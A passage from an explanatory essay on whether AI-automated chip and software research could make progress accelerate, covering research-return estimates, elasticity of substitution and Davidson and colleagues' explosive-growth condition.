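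A loop that can't keep accelerating could still improve chips a lot. Suppose research input rises 2.5-fold overnight and stays there. Price-performance would at first grow by 70% a year instead of 28%. Growth would slow as improvements got harder to find, returning to 28% after about 11 years. By then chips would be nearly 100 times as cost-effective as at the start, compared with 20 times if growth had stayed at 28%.

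### Evidence on the elasticity

The most relevant estimate covers all US research, not chips specifically. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured research output by patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated an elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research labour of 0.7 to 0.8. With a 60% cognitive share, that would let AI multiply research input by between 8 and 39. They argue that ideas haven't become harder to find, but that the equipment needed to find them has become scarcer. If that holds for chips, some of the past fall in research productivity came from an equipment shortage that AI researchers wouldn't relieve.

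Other economists think the elasticity is lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks in which the least productive tasks limit total output, and use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Most studies of how easily equipment replaces labour find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard these values as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the values also include the gains from automating more tasks.

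They also point to what American businesses pay for computing. Computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as its price fell.

This evidence covers the production of goods and services, and research may be different. At 0.3, unlimited thinking would speed up chip research by only about half, which seems low given how much chip design happens on computers. In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in the American computer and electronics industry also rose by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, so weak links don't rule out fast progress when all the inputs grow together.

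In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the task approach to research itself. His usual assumption is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, based partly on a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones that estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The elasticity seemed to be below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But that study looked at how a team's results depend on its different members, so it measures how well one person makes up for another, not whether thinking can make up for a missing test wafer.

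Jones also points out that computers do arithmetic vastly faster than people, and microscopes and telescopes show what the eye can't see, yet the fields that use them haven't sped up by anything like the same factor. Chips fit this pattern, since decades of better computers for engineers haven't made transistor counts double any faster. But human engineers may have been the bottleneck in those decades. AI would remove that bottleneck, and the history doesn't show how soon experiments would become the next one.

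Jones's model gives a higher maximum than 2.5 because it holds the research budget fixed rather than the number of experiments. If AI does the thinking for almost nothing, a company can spend its staff budget on experiments instead. Experiments then rise from 40% to 100% of the research budget, so the company can run 2.5 times as many. Combined with the 2.5-fold gain possible with a fixed number of experiments, this raises research input 6.25-fold. This assumes the company can buy more equipment and test wafers without driving up their price.

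The share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In one of Jones's examples, machines already account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely productive and took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, research would go 225 times as fast, compared with four times as fast if they took over 25%. These figures are upper limits, because in the example every machine in the laboratory, including the microscopes, becomes infinitely productive.

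He expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and possibly modest gains in fields where experiments take up much of the work. Chip design is closer to the first group, and manufacturing research to the second.

### AlphaChip and AI chip-design tools

AlphaChip, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known AI system for chip design. It decides where to put a chip's larger blocks, such as memories. Good positions shorten the wires between blocks, which speeds up signals and saves power. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU chips.

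Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, disputed the result in 2023. The group rebuilt the method and found that human experts and simulated annealing, an older optimisation technique, generally did better. Google's team replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used much less computation and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip. *Nature* let the paper stand and published an addendum in 2024.

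AlphaChip's layouts are in working chips, whoever is right about the alternatives, but their effect on price-performance is probably small. Google says the system placed 25 blocks of Trillium, a TPU announced in 2024, and made the wires 6.2% shorter than human designers had. Trillium's peak speed is 4.7 times that of the earlier TPU v5e, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from elsewhere.

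Newer tools cover more of the design process. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 to build AI that designs the chips AI runs on. In February 2026 Cadence, one of the largest sellers of chip-design software, launched an AI agent that it says makes engineers up to ten times as productive at some design and checking tasks.

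These figures describe wire length or engineers' time, and neither translates directly into FLOP per dollar. Suppose a chip takes two years to design and another year to make and test. Designing it ten times as fast would cut the total from 36 months to about 14, so new designs could come out 2.5 times as often. But if a better manufacturing process arrives only every two or three years, the extra designs would all use the same transistors and could improve only by arranging them better.

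Better chip design may still offer large gains. Nearly all the progress between NVIDIA's P100 and GB300 came from specialised circuits and shorter number formats. These are mostly design choices, although designers also needed the extra transistors from new manufacturing processes. A feedback loop that automated only design might therefore have sped up AI chips considerably over the past decade. It is less clear that design can offer as much over the next decade, because number formats are already down to 4 bits.

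### Getting more from each experiment

AI could also reduce the number of test wafers that manufacturing research needs. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, tested this with a game. Engineers and algorithms competed to find the right settings for etching a hole in a simulated wafer, and paid for every test they ran. The best engineer reached the target for about $105,000. Algorithms that started from scratch almost always did worse. But when that engineer did the early work and an algorithm then made the fine adjustments, the cost fell by about half.

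If AI halved the wafers needed across all chip research, the effect would equal that of doubling experimental capacity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum rise in research input would go from 2.5-fold to 5-fold. The algorithms in the game were standard optimisation methods with no knowledge of etching. An AI system with an engineer's knowledge might also handle the early stages, where the algorithms failed.

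Simulation can replace some wafers and speed up the preparation for real ones. NVIDIA said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could cut the time needed to do the calculations for a lithography mask, the stencil for a circuit pattern, from two weeks to one night. Any work that moves from the factory to the computer raises the cognitive share. It also joins the chip-technology loop, because cheaper chips make simulation cheaper.

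Simulators need measurements from real wafers to be accurate. They are least reliable for new materials and rare defects, where engineers most need experiments.

### Expanding experimental capacity

The maximum of 2.5 holds only if the number of experiments is fixed, but chip companies can run more by buying equipment and building pilot lines. They have a strong incentive to do so when AI chips are profitable. The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, raised its research spending by 35% in 2025, when its operating profit more than doubled.

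If thinking is so plentiful that experiments are the only constraint, research input rises in proportion to experimental capacity, E. Price-performance then eventually grows r times as fast as E. If r is 5 and λ is 1, progress accelerates only if E rises by more than 15% with each doubling of price-performance.

This requirement is modest at today's pace. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, capacity has to grow by about 6% a year, roughly as fast as cumulative research has been growing. The required growth rises as progress speeds up, to 32% a year if price-performance doubles every six months and 74% if it doubles every three months. At some point equipment suppliers can't keep up, and their growth then determines how fast price-performance can improve.

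Progress could still be fast, because price-performance would eventually double about every five and a half months if the whole industry expanded its experiments by 35% a year for long enough. SK hynix's budget is only a loose guide to how fast the industry could expand them, because it covers staff as well as equipment, and one company can grow by outbidding others for the same machines. ASML sold only 44 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines in 2024, and researchers compete for them with factories that make chips for sale. Experiments on newer processes also tend to cost more, so a 35% larger budget buys less than 35% more of the experiments that matter.

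More equipment also doesn't make a single experiment quicker. Suppose a new process needs eight successive rounds of test wafers, each taking three months. Twice as many wafers would let engineers try twice as many variations in each round, but development would still take two years unless they learned enough to skip some rounds. Trammell describes this kind of limit on parallel work, which means a lower λ in the equation.

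Robots could eventually build the equipment. Experimental capacity would then grow with the number of robots, so the chip-technology loop would depend on the chip-production loop. Forethought thinks the production loop would very likely accelerate, since twice as many robots can build new robots twice as fast. The production loop also has the longest delays, but Forethought expects AI to shorten them as it improves, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. Until then, progress that needs new machines would lag behind improvements to designs that work with existing ones.

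## Growth models that combine chips and software

New AI software runs on existing chips, so it doesn't require a new pilot line or another ASML machine. Better software could keep increasing the number of AI researchers while equipment delays hold up chip research. But software research may have lower returns than chip research, perhaps too low for the software loop to accelerate by itself.

Strong research returns in either chips or software could therefore make up for weak returns in the other. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the condition for accelerating growth is considerably stricter for software alone than for software and hardware together.

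### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists central estimates of r for five kinds of software, all from Erdil and colleagues' work:

| Type of software | What became more efficient | r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Running the program | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Solving a problem | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training a system | 1.4 |
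| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Learning from limited practice | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | Solving a problem | 3.5 |

Only the chess figure is based on detailed data. The feedback loop also depends on how much compute AI systems need to run, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. The figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning measure a slightly different quantity, the compute that systems need to learn.

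Efficiency figures leave out the new abilities AI systems gain and the improvements developers make to finished models with better prompts and tools. Forethought thinks each could as much as double r, which would put r between 1 and 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because software researchers would have less computation for experiments if the stock of chips stopped growing. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make similar adjustments and estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

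Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research input by counting published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.8, with the highest for language models. But papers on language models are a poor record of the research behind those models. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from image recognition.

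Ho and Whitfill also estimated research input from OpenAI's growth. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computation grew by about 130% a year and its staff by about 85%, both as continuous rates. With a two-thirds weight on computation, research input grew by about 115% a year. Training efficiency for language models grew by about 110%, so r is just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r.

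The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether returns to software research are above or below the threshold. If they are slightly below it, a small contribution from chips could be enough for self-acceleration.

### Why the two values add up

Doubling software efficiency halves the computation each AI researcher needs, and doubling chips' price-performance halves the cost of that computation. Either change lets a company with a fixed budget run twice as many AI researchers, and both together let it run four times as many.

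Now suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips, so that neither loop could accelerate by itself. Doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research teams in both fields. Software efficiency eventually doubles 0.7 times and price-performance 0.6 times. Together they allow 1.3 further doublings of the number of AI researchers, more than the one doubling that started the process. With both kinds of research fully automated, progress accelerates if:

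r for software + r for chips > 1

If r for chips is 5, or even the 3 that remains after Forethought's adjustment for equipment, chips pass the threshold of 1 without software's contribution. Adding software matters if those estimates are badly wrong, or if physical limits have lowered r for chips by the time AI takes over the research. Chips would then need to contribute only 0.3 if software contributes 0.7, or 0.6 if software contributes 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

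### A condition for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues generalise this sum in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their model, AI can also help to produce ordinary goods and services, and higher output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if:

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

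Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy. The left side shows how many percent AI labour eventually rises in response to an initial 1% increase. Each term is one route by which AI labour leads to more AI labour:

- f_Y is for the production of goods and services. If AI does 10% of these tasks, 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by 0.1%. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it can buy 0.1% more of them.
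- f_S × r_S is for software research, which lets each chip run more AI workers.
- f_H × r_H is for chip research, which lets each dollar buy more computation.
- f_A × r_A / (1 − α) is for research in the rest of the economy. α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. When productivity rises, the economy can also build more machines and buildings, which raises output further. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%.

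Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. If AI did every task, production would contribute 1, software research 1, chip research 5 and other research 0.53. Chip research would supply about two thirds of the 7.53 total.

The model takes its values for chips and for the wider economy from Bloom and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence that r for chips is 5. Its growth rate for the number of chip researchers, 7.4% a year, is the model's 37% annual growth in chip performance divided by 5. With an r of 3, it would have been 12.3%. The 7.4% is close to Bloom and colleagues' 6.8%, but that doesn't confirm either the 5 or the 37%.

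The condition gives a different threshold depending on which tasks AI takes over:

| What AI automates | Left side at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | About 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Chip and software research | 6 | 17% |
| Production and other research | 1.53 | 65% |
| Everything equally | 7.53 | 13% |

With these values, the threshold is 100% for software alone, 20% for chips alone and 17% for the two combined, so the combined result depends mostly on chips.

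*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, states that automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in production. The values above give a factor of five relative to production, and about nine relative to research in the rest of the economy. Either way, a small error in r for chips matters more than a large error in most of the other inputs.

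The effect of automation also grows quickly near the threshold. If the left side equals x, with x below 1, an initial gain in AI labour leads to a further gain x times as large, then one x² times as large, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − x) times the initial gain, which is twice the initial gain when x is 0.5 and ten times when x is 0.9. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13% to make growth explosive.

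### The thresholds with a lower r for chips

The table below repeats the calculation with lower values of r for chips. The value of 3 is the one adjusted for equipment.

| r for chips | Chip research only | Chip and software research | Everything equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 28% |

If r for chips falls from 5 to 1, the chips-only threshold rises by 80 percentage points, but the threshold for the whole economy rises by only 15 points. The other feedback loops matter more when the chip loop is weak. At an r of 1, chips contribute 1 of the total of 3.53.

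A lower r for software makes less difference. If it is 1/3 rather than 1, the threshold for automating everything equally rises from 13% to 15% when r for chips is 5, and from 28% to 35% when r for chips is 1.

So the claim that AI could trigger explosive growth by doing a modest share of all tasks doesn't depend on the figure of 5, because the threshold is well under a third even with an r of 1 for chips. Whatever the value of r, the claim assumes that AI labour can always substitute for human labour.

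### Software research also needs chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computation. The simple sum leaves this out and treats software research as pure thought. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for computation one of the strongest objections to the idea that software could accelerate by itself.

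Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computation and one third on people. If the two combine with those weights and computation stays fixed, the effective r for software alone is a third of the estimated value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. A fixed supply of equipment lowers r for chips in the same way.

Using this reduced value unchanged in a model where chips also improve would be a mistake, because better chips make experiments cheaper. Suppose r for software is 1 before the reduction. If price-performance rises by 1%, an AI company can afford 1% more researchers and 1% more experiments, so research input rises by 1% and software eventually improves by 1%. That improvement allows another 1% more researchers, which raises research input, and eventually software, by a further third of 1%, and so on. The total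 gain in software is 1% + 1/3% + 1/9% + …, or 1.5%.

Together with the original 1% from chips, AI labour rises by 2.5%. The two loops therefore accelerate if chip research turns each 1% rise in AI labour into more than a 0.4% rise in price-performance. If software research is fully automated, AI would need to do 8% of chip research when r for chips is 5, and 40% when it is 1. Adding the reduced software value to the chip value instead would have given thresholds of 13% and 67%.

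A shortage of experiments is thus a serious objection to acceleration from software alone, but a much weaker one when chips are improving.

The reduction to a third may also be too large. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for experiments as well as for running AI systems. If they reduce both equally, software progress alone allows enough additional experiments, and r doesn't need to be reduced. AI companies can also learn about large models from small ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

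Past researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of computation. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to keep searching at the same scale, and might run out of easy improvements sooner. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation with values chosen to match recent trends in AI. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth.

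In the condition above, fully automated software research contributes 1, and 5% automation elsewhere contributes 0.33. The total of 1.33 is above the threshold, but three quarters of it comes from software, so the simulation depends much more on r for software than the 13% threshold does. Growth is explosive only if r for software is above 0.67. Most of the central estimates are higher, but Davidson and Houlden's range extends down to 0.4.

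Lowering r for chips makes less difference here. A drop from 3 to 1 raises the minimum r needed for software from 0.77 to 0.87.

The scarcity of experiments could also change the outcome. If computation makes up two thirds of the input to software research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a singularity requires about 6% automation elsewhere, slightly more than the simulation's 5%. A modest change in how the simulation treats experiments therefore determines whether it produces a singularity.

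The six-year figure also depends on unrealistically high rates of investment. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better chips explain only part of that growth. If chip performance per dollar grew by 37% a year, continuing that trend for six more years would require about 135 times as much hardware, measured by cost.

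AI companies have been able to expand so quickly because spending on AI chips started as a small share of the economy. Growth can speed up for a while as that share rises, but the share can't rise forever. The formal condition therefore assumes a constant share. The six-year figure doesn't follow from this condition, and Davidson and colleagues describe it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

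### Tasks that AI can't take over

All these thresholds assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With an elasticity below 1, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck, as they also do when chip research is considered by itself.

For example, suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does 15% of tasks everywhere. The left side of the condition starts at 1.13, just above the threshold. Once AI puts ten times as much labour into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs, a further 1% increase in AI labour adds only 0.017% to the total, and the left side has fallen to about 0.13.

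Even if AI labour were infinite and everyone moved to the tasks that aren't automated, the total work done by people and AI would rise only about 1.4-fold. As AI labour grows, adding more of it becomes less useful, an effect economists call "endogenous dampening". At any fixed level of partial automation, acceleration is therefore only temporary.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but they argue that the level of automation won't stay fixed and that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

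With an elasticity of 0.5 and plentiful AI labour, halving the share of tasks that still need people quadruples the total work done, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and there are half as many bottlenecks. If that share halved every ten years in chip research, research input would grow by about 14% a year. With an r of 5, price-performance would eventually grow by about 69% a year, nearly twice the model's current rate.

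But 69% would be a steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving would have to take less time than the one before. That could happen, since better AI systems should be able to take over harder tasks. But this is a separate assumption that can't be tested with r, because past research on chips shows how much progress a given amount of work produced, not how quickly machines can learn to do that work.

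AI might also never take over a few tasks. If these are the last 5%, total work can rise at most 400-fold. That limit rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense but still allows a very large increase in research, so the bottleneck argument is much stronger against infinite growth than against several years of extremely fast progress.

### The chance that the two loops accelerate

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone, and 75% for the two together. Adding chip production raises its estimate to 90%.

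If the strengths of the software and chip loops were unrelated, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 82.5%. The chance for the pair would be higher, because two loops that are each slightly too weak can pass the threshold together. Forethought's estimate for the pair is lower, at 75%, because Forethought expects the strengths to be correlated. For example, if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, perhaps because people are already close to being limited by experiments, every loop is weaker than it appears from the data.

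Correlation between the strengths of the chip and software feedback loops makes extreme outcomes more likely. If intelligence is very useful for research, both loops are strong and progress accelerates quickly, but if it isn't, combining them doesn't help much.

Adding up r values from separate studies also has this weakness. With full automation, the formula gives a sum of about 6, or 4 after allowing for equipment in chip research. Errors as large as those reported in the software studies couldn't bring either sum below 1. Most of Forethought's 25% chance of no acceleration must therefore come from doubts about the formula or about how well it applies to AI researchers. More data on the history of chips would do little to remove those doubts.

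### Crossing the threshold and moving fast

Growth that is explosive in the mathematical sense can still be slow for a long time. Davidson and colleagues say that if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause explosive growth, output may take many decades to become infinite.

Suppose, for the chip loop alone, that r is 5, λ is 1 and AI does 21% of chip research, just above the 20% threshold. If the first doubling of price-performance takes two years, each later doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings take about 290 years in total. With 40% automation the total is about 15 years, and with full automation it is less than five. For planning over the next decade, the difference between 19% and 21% automation is therefore negligible compared with the difference between 21% and 40%.

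Progress can also be very fast below the threshold. Forethought expects that when AI can do all of AI research, companies will soon be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Software efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with about every six months before. If the first doubling takes a month and r for software is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five still take about ten months in total and make AI software about 30 times as efficient. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than 8.

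The two loops also run at different speeds, because new chips take much longer to come into use than new algorithms. If software has an r of 0.7 and chips have an r of 3, the combined loop is well above the threshold, but for the first year or two most of the feedback would come from software. Progress might surge when AI took over the research, slow as software improvements became harder to find, and speed up again when better chips arrived. During the slowdown, observers could easily conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration.

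The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes also apply to the combined loop. In software research, extra computation lets researchers run more experiments at once but not finish any one of them sooner. Faster chips would help, but much of the recent gain in price-performance came from doing more calculations in parallel, which does less to shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in sequence.

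When chips and software improve together, the number of AI agents doing research grows faster than it would from either alone, so limits on parallel work matter sooner. Historical growth rates are a poor guide to those limits because human research teams never grew that fast. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better tools for coordinating the agents would show whether the limit can rise as quickly as the number of agents.
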